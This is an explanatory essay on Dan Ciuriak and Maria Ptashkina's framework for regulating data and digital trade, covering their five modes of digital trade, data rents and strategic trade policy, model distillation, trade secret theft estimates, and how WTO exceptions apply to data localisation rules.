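# Dan Ciuriak and Maria Ptashkina on regulating data and digital trade

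## What data does in international trade, and the framework proposed for it

Digital trade is cross-border trade in digital products, or in goods and services that people order, arrange or deliver over the internet. All of it depends on data. For example, booking a hotel from abroad requires sending a name, a date and a card number across a border. Companies also keep much of the data they receive and assemble it into databases, which help them target advertising and train artificial intelligence (AI). Governments regulate data for many reasons, some of which have little to do with trade, but the trade treaties they have signed limit what they may do.

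*Toward a Robust Architecture for the Regulation of Data and Digital Trade* is about how to fit the regulation and the treaties together. The economists Dan Ciuriak and Maria Ptashkina published it on 15 April 2020 with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Waterloo, Ontario. Ciuriak is a senior fellow at CIGI and runs a consulting firm. He was previously deputy chief economist at Canada's foreign and trade ministry, where he was responsible for the economic analysis behind trade negotiations and litigation. Ptashkina was then a doctoral candidate in economics at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona.

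The paper starts with "datafication", the capture of information about people, firms and societies in a form that computers can analyse. Whoever holds this information can use it to change the behaviour that produced it, for economic, political or geopolitical advantage. By 2020, the World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers the multilateral agreements on trade in goods, services and intellectual property, had opened talks on e-commerce. Specialists in competition, taxation, privacy and cybersecurity were working on other parts of the problem. Ciuriak and Ptashkina proposed a conceptual framework for considering these efforts together. It is meant to help governments reconcile their competing priorities at home and then prepare for an international agreement.

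### Three pillars, and four roles for data

The framework groups the policy problems under three pillars. One of them, "economic value capture", concerns who gets the income that data generates. Suppose a foreign platform records what a country's residents search for and buy, uses those records to sell advertising, and earns its profit elsewhere. The country's government has to decide whether to tax that income, regulate the platform or encourage a domestic rival.

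"Sovereignty in public choice" concerns a society's ability to make its own collective decisions about data and its effects. Germany made such a decision in 2017, when it extended its criminal law on speech to social media. Platforms with more than two million registered users in the country could then be fined up to €50 million for leaving clearly unlawful posts up for more than 24 hours. The United States, whose constitution protects speech, has chosen differently.

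"National security" covers threats to the state that arise from access to data and control of digital systems. One problem is whether to allow foreign equipment into a telecommunications network. China's Cybersecurity Law of 2017 requires a security inspection before installation. Japan exempted its security screening of telecommunications and internet-based services from its obligations under the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), a regional trade agreement.

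*The Digital Transformation and the Transformation of International Trade* (Ciuriak and Ptashkina, 2018) described the German, Chinese and Japanese measures two years before the framework appeared. The issue paper also discusses China's "Great Firewall", which fits under more than one pillar. It censors foreign content, which is a matter of public choice (or at least state choice), but it also let Chinese internet companies establish themselves and grow before they faced foreign competition.

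Such overlaps follow from the nature of data. In the abstract of their 2020 paper, Ciuriak and Ptashkina give data four roles: it is the medium of digital transactions, a capital asset, part of the intangible infrastructure of the digital economy, and "the very fabric of a modern information society". For example, when a shopper uses a payment app to pay a foreign seller, the message that carries the payment is the medium of the transaction. The app's owner stores the record with millions of others and uses the collection to target advertising, so the collection is capital. If other businesses come to depend on the collection to confirm who their customers are, it also serves as infrastructure. The records are part of the fabric of society too, because together they show how a whole population lives.

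Now suppose the government requires the app's owner to keep all payment records on servers inside the country, a rule known as data localisation. Foreign sellers face higher costs, which is a trade question. Local AI developers may find it easier to obtain data, which is industrial policy. Police and courts can get the records more easily, and the shopper's privacy improves or worsens depending on who in the country may read them. A treaty promise to let data flow freely limits such rules and so affects the same interests, even if the negotiators were thinking only of the shopper's payment.

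Later writers have made much the same observation. According to Digital Watch's *How to construct a global governance architecture for digital trade* (2021), much of the data that crosses borders does not strictly relate to trade in goods or services. IISD's *Digital Trade and Global Data Governance* lists privacy, cybersecurity, law enforcement, regulatory supervision and fair competition among the sound reasons governments may have for restricting data flows. Shaffer (2021), in *Trade Law in a Data Driven Economy*, counts seven risks, from winner-take-all companies to surveillance and social polarisation, and concludes that trade agreements should defer to national regulation. Ciuriak and Ptashkina instead ask how national policies and multilateral commitments can be reconciled, and their framework does not fix in advance which should give way.

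### Five modes of digital trade

Much of this rests on the description of trade in the 2018 issue paper. Digital trade had no settled definition at the time. The United States International Trade Commission, for instance, left most physical goods ordered online out of its definition in 2013, then adopted a broader one in 2016. Ciuriak and Ptashkina instead divided the field into five modes, according to what the parties exchange and whether each party is a business or a household.

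Mode 1 covers digital products that a customer downloads, streams or uses in the cloud, along with internet access itself. A subscriber watching a film on Netflix is a simple case. Ciuriak and Ptashkina give a harder example, in which a Canadian travelling in the United Kingdom downloads an article from a server in Korea, through a company based in the United States. Trade statistics and treaties need an exporting and an importing country, but here the exporter could be Korea or the United States, and the importer could be Canada or the United Kingdom.

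Judged by the server's location, the exporter is Korea. But companies rent storage and computing power wherever it suits them, so a server's location is little guide to where anyone did the work. If the Canadian pays for the article, tax principles offer a better answer. Guidelines from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) use the place where a company carries out its profit-making activities and creates value, which here is probably the United States. For the importing country, the European Union's value-added tax rules use the consumer's location, usually established by a billing address or bank details, which makes Canada the importer. But Ciuriak and Ptashkina also cite an EU rule for mobile calls, under which a French customer pays French tax on calls made in France and Greek tax on calls made in Greece. Under a similar rule, the importer would be the United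 Kingdom. If the article is free, there may be no taxable sale to locate. Ciuriak and Ptashkina conclude that Mode 1 is really trade by companies, not between countries.

In Mode 2 a business sells ordinary goods or services, and the internet only brings the parties together. For example, a household orders a kettle from a foreign seller on Amazon or books a flight, or a company sends its bookkeeping to a contractor abroad. Conventional statistics capture this trade in principle, although they probably classify the products less accurately. Free trade agreements were not designed for retail purchases. The distinction between Modes 1 and 2 is not entirely clear, since Ciuriak and Ptashkina put "purchasing software" under Mode 2, although a program that the buyer downloads is also a digital product.

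Mode 3 is trade between households, as when a visitor rents a flat in Barcelona from its owner through Airbnb. The owner earns more from an existing asset. The transaction also bypasses hotels and the taxes and regulations that apply to them, and official statistics may miss it. Ciuriak and Ptashkina link Airbnb to an unprecedented rise in Barcelona's rents.

In Mode 4, a household sells labour to a business, reversing the usual direction of commerce. In Ciuriak and Ptashkina's example, a German start-up uses Fiverr, an online marketplace for freelancers, to hire a website designer in the Philippines who charges less than a German would. The designer needs no visa, and the website does not go through customs. German employment law would give a worker hired in Germany a minimum wage, paid holidays and social insurance, but it does not obviously cover the designer. Ciuriak and Ptashkina therefore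 expect disputes over social insurance contributions and "social dumping".

They equate this mode with the movement of people, the fourth mode of supply in the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), the WTO's treaty on services. The comparison is fair economically, because the start-up obtains foreign labour, but it fits the legal definition less well. The GATS defines its fourth mode by a person's presence in the other country, and the designer has stayed at home, so a trade lawyer would more naturally call the transaction cross-border supply. The distinction matters because governments make separate commitments for each mode of supply.

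### Trade without an invoice

Mode 5, the "capitalisation of data flows", differs in kind from the other modes because it covers the new practice of compiling data into databases that earn money. Data itself moves in every digital transaction, and businesses exchanged electronic documents long before anyone spoke of a data-driven economy, the authors' term for an economy in which large data sets are an essential capital asset.

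When a user in one country opens a free account on a platform in another, the platform records what the user searches for, posts and buys. It adds this activity to a database, which it uses to sell advertising or improve its software. Ciuriak and Ptashkina argue that the user and the platform are in effect bartering data for a service. Because no money changes hands, the exchange produces no invoice or receipt and does not appear in records of trade or payments. The platform's advertising sales may well appear, but those are separate transactions with different customers. Connected cars, refrigerators and aircraft also send data continuously to companies, again without a price.

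This data is commercially important because it has no easy substitute. A company can often design around a rival's patent, but it cannot train an algorithm on data it cannot obtain. Access to data may therefore be worth more than the immediate sale, and Ciuriak and Ptashkina expect firms to bid low for projects to secure it. Their extreme case is the Chinese company Baidu, which announced plans to give away its self-driving software in exchange for the resulting data.

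The 2018 paper cites two estimates of the barter's value, which it calls preliminary. One puts the benefit to American consumers in 2015 at about $300 billion, or 1.8 percent of gross domestic product (GDP). The authors calculated it from a table in *Measuring the “Free” Digital Economy Within the GDP and Productivity Accounts*, a 2017 study by Nakamura, Samuels and Soloveichik, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia and the US Bureau of Economic Analysis.

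Nakamura and colleagues explain their method with a small invented economy. An entertainer sells 100 tickets to an online show at $2 each, and a soap maker sells 800 bars at $1 each, so total output is $1,000. The soap maker then pays the entertainer $200 to mention the soap, cuts its other selling costs by the same amount, and the show becomes free. Households consume the same things as before, but measured output falls to $800 because the show now counts as a cost of selling soap. Nakamura and colleagues restore the missing $200 by supposing that the soap maker pays households to watch the advertisement and that households spend the money on the show. Applied to the whole American economy, the method values free content at what it cost to produce.

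The result is a poor measure of Mode 5. The table gives $316 billion for 2015, but nearly $190 billion of that is print, television and other audio-visual content. Only about $128 billion is digital, of which $28 billion is content supported by advertising, the category that includes Google and Facebook. The other $100 billion is material companies produce to market themselves, such as corporate websites and free games. The study treats the barter as an exchange of consumers' attention for content, and does not estimate the value of the data that some of these sites and games also collect.

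The figure also does not measure what consumers gain, although Ciuriak and Ptashkina describe it as "consumer benefits". Nakamura and colleagues state that production cost does not measure welfare or willingness to pay. Schreyer (2019), in *A Note on the Value of Free Services*, cites experiments in which people were asked to choose between services and other options. The results suggest that users may value a free service well above the advertising or data revenue it brings in. The estimate also provides no information about the cross-border part of the exchange, because Nakamura and colleagues found no data on net exports of online media and assumed that they were zero.

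The other estimate, for a single company, comes from a 2016 Wall Street Journal article and attributes about 86 percent of Facebook's value in 2014 to intangible assets. Such calculations usually subtract a company's book value (its recorded assets less its liabilities) from its stock-market value. The difference is what investors pay for everything the accounts omit, including user data, the algorithms that analyse it and the brand. American accounting rules keep such items off the balance sheet. Accounting professor Baruch Lev dismisses this practice as "19th-century accounting" in NYU Stern's excerpt from the same article, *Professor Baruch Lev discusses the problem of how to value intangible company assets* (2016).

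Saxton (2022), in *Using Data Analytics and Social Media to ‘Measure’ Off-the-Books Intangible Assets*, gives later figures for Facebook. At a share price of $209.84, the company was worth $571 billion and had a book value of $125 billion, leaving $446 billion, or 78 percent, for intangibles. If the share price had halved overnight, intangibles would have fallen to about 56 percent of the company's value, even though its user data would have been unchanged. The intangible value also includes patents, copyrights and the earnings investors expect from a dominant market position. Ciuriak and Ptashkina acknowledge the patents and copyrights and judge that data's part "would appear to be large", but they have no way to separate it out. The figure also represents wealth at one moment, so it does not measure how much data crossed a border in a year or what a user abroad received in return.

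The case for treating data flows as trade therefore rests more on the logic of the exchange than on either estimate. That logic is persuasive up to a point, since companies spend heavily on services they provide for free. But a government could not use these estimates to work out its country's balance of trade in data.

### Old rules and new frictions

WTO rules are in principle technologically neutral, which means that they apply to a transaction whatever technology the parties use. The rules on goods cover a kettle whether the buyer ordered it in a shop or online. The GATS likewise treats advice the same whether it is given in person, posted as a document, delivered by telephone or sent over the internet. WTO dispute panels confirmed the principle in two cases, on American restrictions on online gambling and Chinese restrictions on publications and audio-visual products. Intellectual property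 rules extend to digital trade in the same way. A government that has opened a services market has therefore generally opened it to online suppliers as well, and an ordinary trade barrier also obstructs digital trade.

Digital trade depends on internet access and the movement of data, and governments can restrict both, so neutrality does not solve every problem. Ciuriak and Ptashkina compared lists of barriers from two government sources, a business federation and a research institute, and sorted the barriers into eight categories.

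| Friction | Example | Modes mainly affected |
|---|---|---|
| Enabling environment | Blocking or filtering of websites | 1 and 5 |
| Technical trading restrictions | Burdensome rules on electronic signatures or payments | 1 to 4 |
| Technology barriers | Compulsory disclosure of source code or encryption keys | 1 to 4 |
| Data localisation | Compulsory storage on local servers | 1 to 4 as a cost; fundamental to 5 |
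| Intellectual property rights | Software piracy, theft of trade secrets | All |
| Establishment restrictions | Compulsory partnership with a local company | 1 to 4 |
| Fiscal restrictions | Customs duties on electronic transmissions | 1 to 4 |
| State-owned enterprises and public procurement | Preference for domestic suppliers in government contracts | 5 |

The first four are specific to digital trade, while the others have long-standing counterparts in physical trade. Public procurement matters to Mode 5 because a company that wins a contract to run a city's traffic system, for example, also gains access to the data the system produces.

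The categories are biased because their sources record what exporters and their governments object to. The research institute's list, for example, includes a "personal right to data privacy" among the barriers. Such a right creates friction for the company that must comply, but the people who hold it would call it a protection. Ciuriak and Ptashkina note that the EU does not regard many of its own measures as trade barriers.

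## Economic value capture, competition and intellectual property

Many of these frictions help somebody at home. If a government blocks a foreign search engine, for example, a domestic one gets the customers and their data. Ciuriak and Ptashkina explain the appeal of these frictions in terms of economic rent, which is income beyond what an asset or firm needs to earn to stay in its present use. They list "superstar firms" and "strategic trade policy" among the keywords of their 2020 paper, but the argument connecting the two is in the 2018 issue paper.

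### From low costs to trade rivalry

The argument starts with the costs of a digital company, which spends a great deal before it serves anyone and then almost nothing to serve each additional customer. Suppose a company spends $100 million developing translation software and sells it to 30 million people for $10 each. A rival with a slightly worse product would have to spend just as much, but few customers would have a reason to choose the rival's software because the better product can serve everyone. In 1981, the economist Sherwin Rosen described how a small advantage in quality can win a very large share of the market when extra customers cost very little to serve.

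Network effects and data add to the leader's advantage. A messaging app becomes more useful as more people join it, and each user leaves records that help the company improve the service. Ciuriak and Ptashkina cite a 2017 study by David Autor and colleagues as evidence that markets are concentrating. It found rising concentration in a wide range of industries, mostly because "superstar" firms had gained market share. The study is consistent with their argument but does not show that data caused the concentration. Ciuriak and Ptashkina also mention globalisation, cheap online commerce and stronger intellectual property protection as contributing factors.

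In the example, the company takes in $200 million more than the software cost. Investors need some of this to compensate them for the risk of failure, and the rest is rent. If most of the customers live abroad, foreigners pay most of it. Every government would prefer to host the company, because the home country receives the taxes, high salaries and dividends.

Strategic trade policy is government action meant to shift such rents towards a country's own firms. James Brander and Barbara Spencer made the economic case for it in 1985. Suppose companies in two countries could each develop the software. If both do, they share the 30 million customers and competition halves the price to $5, so each takes in $75 million and loses $25 million. Each therefore wants to enter only if the other stays out. If one government promises its company $30 million, that company will make money either way. Its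 foreign rival knows this and stays out, so the subsidy secures a profit of $200 million.

But the other government can make the same promise. Both companies then enter the market, and taxpayers in both countries cover the losses, although customers pay a lower price. The policy also requires officials to predict the costs and profits of an industry that may not exist yet. Ciuriak and Ptashkina do not expect these problems to deter governments, and write that "trade peace is not to be expected."

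Ciuriak and Ptashkina cite as a precedent the 1980s trade disputes over aircraft and dynamic random access memory (DRAM), the chips that hold a computer's working data. Around 1980, technology was increasing economies of scale and giving companies more room to compete on quality, and the United States, Japan and Europe fought over the resulting rents. They argue that the digital economy has the same features in a more extreme form, and that China has joined the competition for these rents.

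The comparison between aircraft and search engines explains governments' motive better than their methods. An aircraft maker has to buy metal and engines for every aircraft, so it cannot serve the whole world at no extra cost. Governments can also tax an aircraft at customs, but a search engine doesn't pass through customs, so they have to compete for its rents through rules on market access, data and technical standards.

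This helps explain why the major powers want different rules. American companies had a large head start, so the United States had the most to gain from open markets. Europe had lost the lead and focused on limiting the costs and risks of digital change, mainly through regulation. China's large population generates a lot of data, and the government has an incentive to keep it from foreign rivals while Chinese companies learn from it. Ciuriak and Ptashkina place small open economies closest to the European Union, because they could lose more from disruption than they could gain in market share.

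### Competition policy and net neutrality

Rents also complicate competition policy. A country whose residents pay rents to a foreign platform gains when regulators weaken the platform's market power. Consumers in the platform's home country gain too, but their government may hesitate to damage a company that brings in foreign income. Ciuriak and Ptashkina contrast the EU's antitrust case against Google, for favouring its own products over competitors', with the US decision not to bring a similar case. That difference has since narrowed. The US Justice Department sued Google in 2020 over its dominance in search, and a federal judge ruled against the company in 2024.

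Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. Without it, a company can pay for faster delivery and gain the quality advantage that wins a digital market, while a start-up with a better product but less money cannot. When Ciuriak and Ptashkina wrote, net neutrality was official doctrine in the EU, but the US Federal Communications Commission was moving to abandon it. They expected this to create a significant divide between the US and the EU, with Canada on the EU's side.

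They also point out that the internet was not fully neutral in either place. Some providers practised "zero rating", which exempts certain apps from a customer's data allowance. The Swedish company Telia, for example, let subscribers keep using particular apps after their data had run out. Large platforms also negotiated direct connections that bypass ordinary traffic, and some built their own infrastructure, such as the cable Microsoft and Facebook laid between Virginia and Bilbao with the telecommunications company Telxius. Rules for internet providers have little effect on a platform that owns the cable, and platforms faced looser rules than telecommunications companies on favouring some customers over others.

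Regulators can also widen access to the data itself. Maciel (2026), in *Data and Digital Trade Law*, a report for the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), points out that one company's use of data doesn't prevent others from using it. Companies exclude competitors through intellectual property rights, contracts and technical barriers. Some trade agreements therefore promote data portability, which lets users take their records to another service, and the EU's Data Act requires companies to share data in some circumstances. Such rules can reduce rents without destroying the data, but they may also weaken the incentive to collect it.

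### Can a company work around missing data?

How long a company can earn rents from data depends on whether rivals can find a substitute. In 2018, before companies sold access to large language models, Ciuriak and Ptashkina claimed that rivals can work around a patent but not around a lack of data. They did not consider distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation challenges their claim because the developer does not need access to the data that trained the stronger model.

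In *Leveraging the Digital Transformation for Development*, Ciuriak and Ptashkina (2019) describe a program that learned without human data, although they use it to show how quickly machines can learn. Alphabet's AlphaGo Zero taught itself the board game Go by playing about 4.9 million games against itself, without records of human play. It then beat an earlier version, which had learned from human games, by 100 games to none. A computer can generate as many useful games of Go as it needs because the game has fixed rules and a clear winner, but it cannot learn what people in Barcelona buy this way.

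Distillation works for a much wider range of tasks. The developer sends the stronger model many questions, records the answers and, where possible, the reasoning behind them, and trains its own model to reproduce both. In *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite*, Reuters (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found Chinese organisations distilling American models in increasingly sophisticated ways.

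According to Reuters, the practice could also undermine American restrictions on chip exports. TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems* explains that the second developer needs far less computing power because another company has already paid for the expensive training. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, who analysed more than 60 of the Chinese papers, considers the reasoning more valuable than the answers because it is much harder to teach.

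Chinese models have become highly competitive. In July 2026 the German broadcaster DW reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, rivalled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on key benchmarks. It is less clear how much distillation has contributed to these gains.

Even if distillation explains only part of this progress, the 2018 claim is too strong for general abilities such as writing code or solving equations. A company can acquire a good part of these from a rival's model without the rival's data, although the model's owner can restrict access. OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, limit the use of their models' outputs for building competing products. The claim is more convincing for data about particular people, machines and places. A competitor cannot learn from a chatbot's answers where a platform's users were this morning or which aircraft engine needs a new part. Ciuriak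 and Ptashkina's argument may therefore overstate how hard it is to erode a lead in AI models, but it does not overstate how hard it is to erode a platform's exclusive hold on its users' records.

### Bargaining with data

Countries without leading platforms or AI companies mostly pay rents to countries that have them. In their 2019 brief, Ciuriak and Ptashkina expect the Global South to be in this position. A few rich countries own most intellectual property, and a patent's 20-year term may outlast the useful life of a digital technology. Ciuriak and Ptashkina advise developing countries to make use of their large populations that generate data, their rapid adoption of mobile phones, and the digital infrastructure their governments have yet to buy. If officials understand the value of these assets, they can get better terms from platforms and suppliers, and in trade negotiations.

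The brief contains no worked example, but suppose a government invites foreign companies to bid for a city's traffic system. If the bidders expect to profit from the data, the government can ask for a lower price, a copy of the data for local companies, or training for local engineers. Officials who overlook the value of the data are likely to give it away.

A small country's bargaining power depends largely on whether the supplier could get similar data elsewhere. Traffic records from one more medium-sized city may add little to a system already trained on records from hundreds. Recordings of a language that few people speak, or medical records from a population with an unusual disease, may have no substitute. The government also has to control the data. It can set conditions in a public contract, but social media users give their data directly to the platform in exchange for a free service.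 To withhold that data, the government might have to block the platform, cutting its own residents off from the service.

In 2018, Ciuriak and Ptashkina thought that Brazil, Russia, India and South Africa had large enough populations to follow China's strategy. They advised smaller developing economies, especially in Africa, to enjoy the internet's free content and take part in digital commerce as best they could. In their 2019 brief, they were more optimistic about what small countries could demand. But they acknowledged that nobody had an established method for valuing a commitment on data, and that developing countries negotiate with less information and less power. They therefore advised against rushing into binding commitments.

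Maciel gives further reasons for doubt. Most of the value of data arises after collection, when someone analyses it and builds a product. But more than half of the world's largest data centres were in the United States and China in 2021, and three American companies now account for 65 percent of spending on cloud infrastructure. A country with unreliable electricity may have to export raw data. Its companies then produce and earn less, which leaves them with less new data to learn from. Digitally deliverable services make up 56 percent of services exports worldwide, but only about 16 percent in the least developed countries.

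The same inequality affects negotiations. Advanced economies usually draft the standard provisions of digital trade agreements, and Maciel writes that the least developed countries have small markets and "little leverage" to demand exceptions. *Data as Capital and Algorithmic Input* makes a similar point about companies in small countries, which often have too few customers and too little data to compete on scale.

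Rivalry between the great powers could help a government bargain. If it can buy its 5G mobile network from either Huawei or a Western supplier, it can use the competition to seek better terms from each. However, the United States has pressed its allies to exclude Huawei, and Maciel warns that a country's choice of technology may raise security concerns among powerful allies. A government that does not dare accept Huawei's offer for these reasons gains little bargaining power from it.

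Regional agreements may be a more dependable source of leverage. Ciuriak and Ptashkina suggest building common digital rules into the African Continental Free Trade Area. Its Digital Trade Protocol now encourages members to pool resources for data centres and cloud systems. Maciel compares this approach with the EU's use of its large market in negotiations. The approach can work only if members refuse separate deals, and the poorest members would have the strongest reason to accept one because they need infrastructure most urgently.

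### Trade secrets and foreign theft

In their 2019 brief, Ciuriak and Ptashkina also advise developing countries to acquire technology "through every means possible", such as free software, academic exchange, migration and foreign investment. American officials have accused China of also acquiring technology through theft, and often cite a cost to the United States of $180 billion to $540 billion a year. Ciuriak and Ptashkina examined this figure in a 2021 CIGI paper on trade secrets.

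Ciuriak and Ptashkina explain in the chapter *Background* that a trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is not generally known, and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to protect. Examples include Coca-Cola's recipe and Google's search algorithm. The protection has no time limit, and companies increasingly rely on it because other forms of intellectual property are a poor fit for data and algorithms.

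The estimate goes back to a 2014 study by Marissa Michel, Craig Stronberg and Peter Geday. They had no direct measure of trade secret theft, so they used the costs of other illicit activities, such as corruption, fraud and narcotics trafficking, as a proxy. They estimated the cost of the theft at 1 to 3 percent of GDP for advanced economies. The Commission on the Theft of American Intellectual Property then applied these percentages to the $18 trillion US economy, which gave a range of $180 billion to $540 billion.

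Michel and colleagues estimate the scale of trade secret theft from the scale of other illegal activities. They considered eight such proxies and relied on four that fell between 1 and 3 percent of GDP. In the chapter *Trade Secrets*, Ciuriak and Ptashkina call this choice arbitrary and object that trade secret theft has nothing evident in common with these activities except illegality. They also argue that the world spends only about 1.8 percent of GDP on research and development, so the estimate implies that thieves take more secrets each year than companies develop. This last objection is weaker, because it applies only to the upper part of the range and because a thief can copy a secret that is many years old.

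Court records suggest much smaller losses. In *Empirical Evidence on Trade Secrets Theft*, Ciuriak and Ptashkina cite data from the advisory firm Stout, which counted about $3 billion in American awards between 1990 and 2019, or about $100 million a year. If the true annual loss were $180 billion, companies would be recovering less than 0.06 percent of it. Ciuriak and Ptashkina find it hard to believe that firms would spend heavily on protecting secrets and then take no legal action over almost all thefts.

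Ciuriak and Ptashkina propose "shrinkage", the share of stock that shops lose to shoplifters, dishonest employees and fraudulent suppliers, as a better proxy for losses from trade secret theft. Shops, like owners of trade secrets, protect their more valuable assets more carefully. American retailers lost 1.62 percent of their inventory in 2019. Ciuriak and Ptashkina apply this rate to the $128.75 billion that foreigners paid that year to use American intellectual property, which gives about $2.1 billion, or 0.01 percent of GDP. The lower end of the usual estimate is 86 times that amount.

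This analogy is not very close. A shopkeeper can discover a theft by counting stock, but a company whose secret has been copied still has the secret and may never notice. Licence payments also cover only the technology that companies are willing to license, which may exclude their most valuable secrets. The two estimates also seem to measure different things. The larger one appears to represent lost sales, and the theft of a secret that would have earned $1 million in licence fees could cost its owner far more in lost customers. Ciuriak and Ptashkina give good reasons to reject the $180 billion estimate, but their $2.1 billion is only a rough guide to the scale of the problem.

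Ciuriak and Ptashkina also cite evidence that industrial espionage can matter to a whole economy. According to a 2017 study, East Germany's productivity gap with West Germany would have been 6.3 percentage points larger at the end of the Cold War without it. They treat this effect as an upper limit for other countries because East Germany had the industrial skill to use what it stole and lagged far enough behind to benefit, a combination they consider rare.

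Companies lose secrets mostly through employees who change jobs. After Anthony Levandowski moved from Google to Uber, for example, Google's sister company Waymo sued Uber, and the case settled for $245 million. Most people who change employers stay in the same country, so another domestic firm usually gains what the first one loses. In *Discussion and Conclusion*, Ciuriak and Ptashkina add that such leaks erode rents and increase competition, and that an economy needs skilled people to carry knowledge between firms. Court cases may overstate the role of employees, however, because a company knows who has left but may not know who has hacked it.

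Stronger trade secret protection could do harm. The law draws no clear line between an employer's secrets and an employee's own skills, so harsher penalties might discourage people from changing jobs. They could also entrench the dominant firms, which hold much of the most valuable data and are best able to guard it. Ciuriak and Ptashkina recommend that governments update and clarify trade secret law without substantially expanding it.

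Ciuriak and Ptashkina argue that technology seldom spreads across borders by itself. Anyone may use expired patents, but poorer countries make little use of them because they lack the skilled staff and practical knowledge that the technology requires. Distillation weakens this point for AI, because a model trained on another model's answers can gain some of that model's abilities without anyone changing jobs. Distillation is not in itself illegal, and trade secret law generally allows people to learn how a product works by studying it.

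## Privacy, sovereignty and national security

Competition for rents explains only part of what governments do about data. South Centre's *The Digital Trade Data Heist* (2026) also lists privacy, national security and taxation among the aims of recent regulation. Ciuriak and Ptashkina's other two pillars cover most of the non-economic aims.

### Where one pillar ends and the other begins

Sovereignty in public choice concerns a society's own decisions about data, whereas national security involves an adversary who could harm the state. Germany and the United States disagree about hate speech, for example, but neither country's law threatens the other.

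In the abstract of their 2020 paper, Ciuriak and Ptashkina mention privacy, cybersecurity and the safeguarding of democratic processes without assigning them to pillars. By these definitions, privacy and content rules belong mainly under public choice, and cybersecurity mainly under national security. But the same data can raise both privacy and security problems. Medical records are a matter of privacy for each patient, and a foreign government that obtained a million people's records, including those of some intelligence officers, could use them for blackmail. In 2018 the United States extended its screening of foreign investment to cover companies that hold sensitive data of this kind.

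Elections also fall under both pillars. In their 2018 issue paper, Ciuriak and Ptashkina quote a report on Germany's 2017 election, in which the far-right party Alternative for Germany hired a Texas consultancy. With advice from Facebook employees, the consultancy aimed advertisements at Germans whose social media use suggested sympathy for the party. A German party ordered this campaign, so whether to allow such targeting is a public choice. If a foreign intelligence service had paid for the same advertisements, they would also have been a security problem.

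It is not always clear who makes a "public choice". IISD cites Chander and Sun's warning that digital sovereignty can support people's rights but can also become a tool of authoritarian rule. A government that censors its critics may call the censorship its society's decision, even if the society had no say.

### The rules of 2018 and what became of them

Ciuriak and Ptashkina compared several approaches to these problems in their issue paper and in a shorter article, *Started the digital trade wars have* (2018).

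| Rules | Data flows and storage | Privacy | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP) | Members must let business data cross borders and may not require local storage, with exceptions | Members need a legal framework, but it can be weak | After the US withdrew, the other 11 members kept these clauses in a successor treaty, the CPTPP |
| Canada–EU agreement (CETA) | No clause on localisation | Each side may adopt the protection it considers appropriate | The EU accepted bans on localisation in later agreements with the UK and Japan |
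| China's Cybersecurity Law | Local storage and security inspections | Companies must retain data and assist the police | China added laws on data security and personal information in 2021 and eased some exports of data in 2024 |
| Privacy scheme of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) | Certification is meant to make transfers easier | Appointed agents certify companies' privacy policies | Seven participants, without China, founded a global version in 2022 |

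The TPP lets a government restrict data flows for a "legitimate public policy objective". The restriction must not discriminate arbitrarily or serve as disguised protectionism, and it must go no further than the objective requires. The privacy clause is much less demanding, because a footnote lets a country comply merely by enforcing the privacy promises that companies choose to make. The Canadian law professor Michael Geist, whom Ciuriak and Ptashkina quote, objected that this is a rule against fraud and not a privacy law.

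In both 2018 papers, Ciuriak and Ptashkina describe the Chinese law too broadly when they say it requires companies to store data in mainland China. The storage rule applies only to operators of "critical information infrastructure" and covers personal information and "important data", which the operators may send abroad after a security assessment. However, the law gives officials wide discretion to decide what counts as critical or important.

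China's trade agreements committed it to very little on data. Its 2015 agreement with Australia has no clause on data flows and excludes the e-commerce chapter from dispute settlement. Ciuriak and Ptashkina therefore expected the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP), a larger Asian agreement that includes China, to avoid the subject. Contrary to their prediction, RCEP, signed in 2020, protects data flows and prohibits localisation requirements. But each member decides for itself whether an exception is necessary, so the effect is close to having no such rules.

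### One storage rule, several purposes

Data localisation is the hardest case for the framework because a single storage rule can serve industrial policy, law enforcement and privacy at once. In 2018, India's central bank ordered payment companies to store their records only in India so that it could supervise them. The rule might also keep the records from foreign intelligence services.

Politicians often combine these purposes. Aaronson (2021), in *Data is disruptive*, cites an Indian minister who regarded data as a sovereign asset and another who called India's control over it "non-negotiable". Thierry Breton, then the EU's internal market commissioner, wanted European data "used for European companies". In Canada, *Emerging Technologies, Game Changers and the Impact on National Security*, a CIGI report, recommends keeping domestic internet traffic in the country for the sake of sovereignty,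 the protection of citizens and economic growth.

Under the GATS, the WTO's services treaty, a rule's purpose matters a great deal. If a foreign payment company's government challenges a rule like India's, it must first show that the rule breaks a commitment, which depends on whether the country has opened its payments market to foreign suppliers. If it has, a rule that applies equally to everyone may still discriminate in practice, because domestic companies already keep their servers at home. If the rule does discriminate, the defending government needs an exception.

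A government could defend a local storage rule on privacy grounds under Article XIV, which permits measures necessary to enforce privacy laws that themselves comply with the treaty. A WTO panel would consider how much the rule contributes to privacy, how much trade it prevents, and whether a milder rule would be enough. For example, the government might instead require encryption, or hold companies responsible for their customers' data wherever they store it. Local storage also protects data less than it appears to, because a hacker can attack a connected server in any country, and the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, lets US courts demand data that American companies hold abroad.

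If the purpose is financial supervision, the government could rely on a separate provision for prudential measures, which protect customers and the stability of the financial system. The complaining country would reply that supervisors need access to the records, which a company can provide from a server abroad.

For national security, Article XIV bis lets a government take action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, but only in relation to military supplies, nuclear materials, and war or another emergency in international relations. In 2019 a panel interpreting the same words in the WTO's treaty on goods decided that panels may check whether an emergency exists, but it left governments wide discretion over how to respond. The United States rejects even this degree of review. Under the panel's reading, ordinary espionage in peacetime might not count as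 such an emergency. A government could still invoke the public order exception in Article XIV, but it would have to show that a fundamental interest of society faced a serious threat and that its action was necessary.

Trade rules contain no exception for helping domestic companies, so a government that wants to build a local data industry has good reason to cite privacy or security instead.

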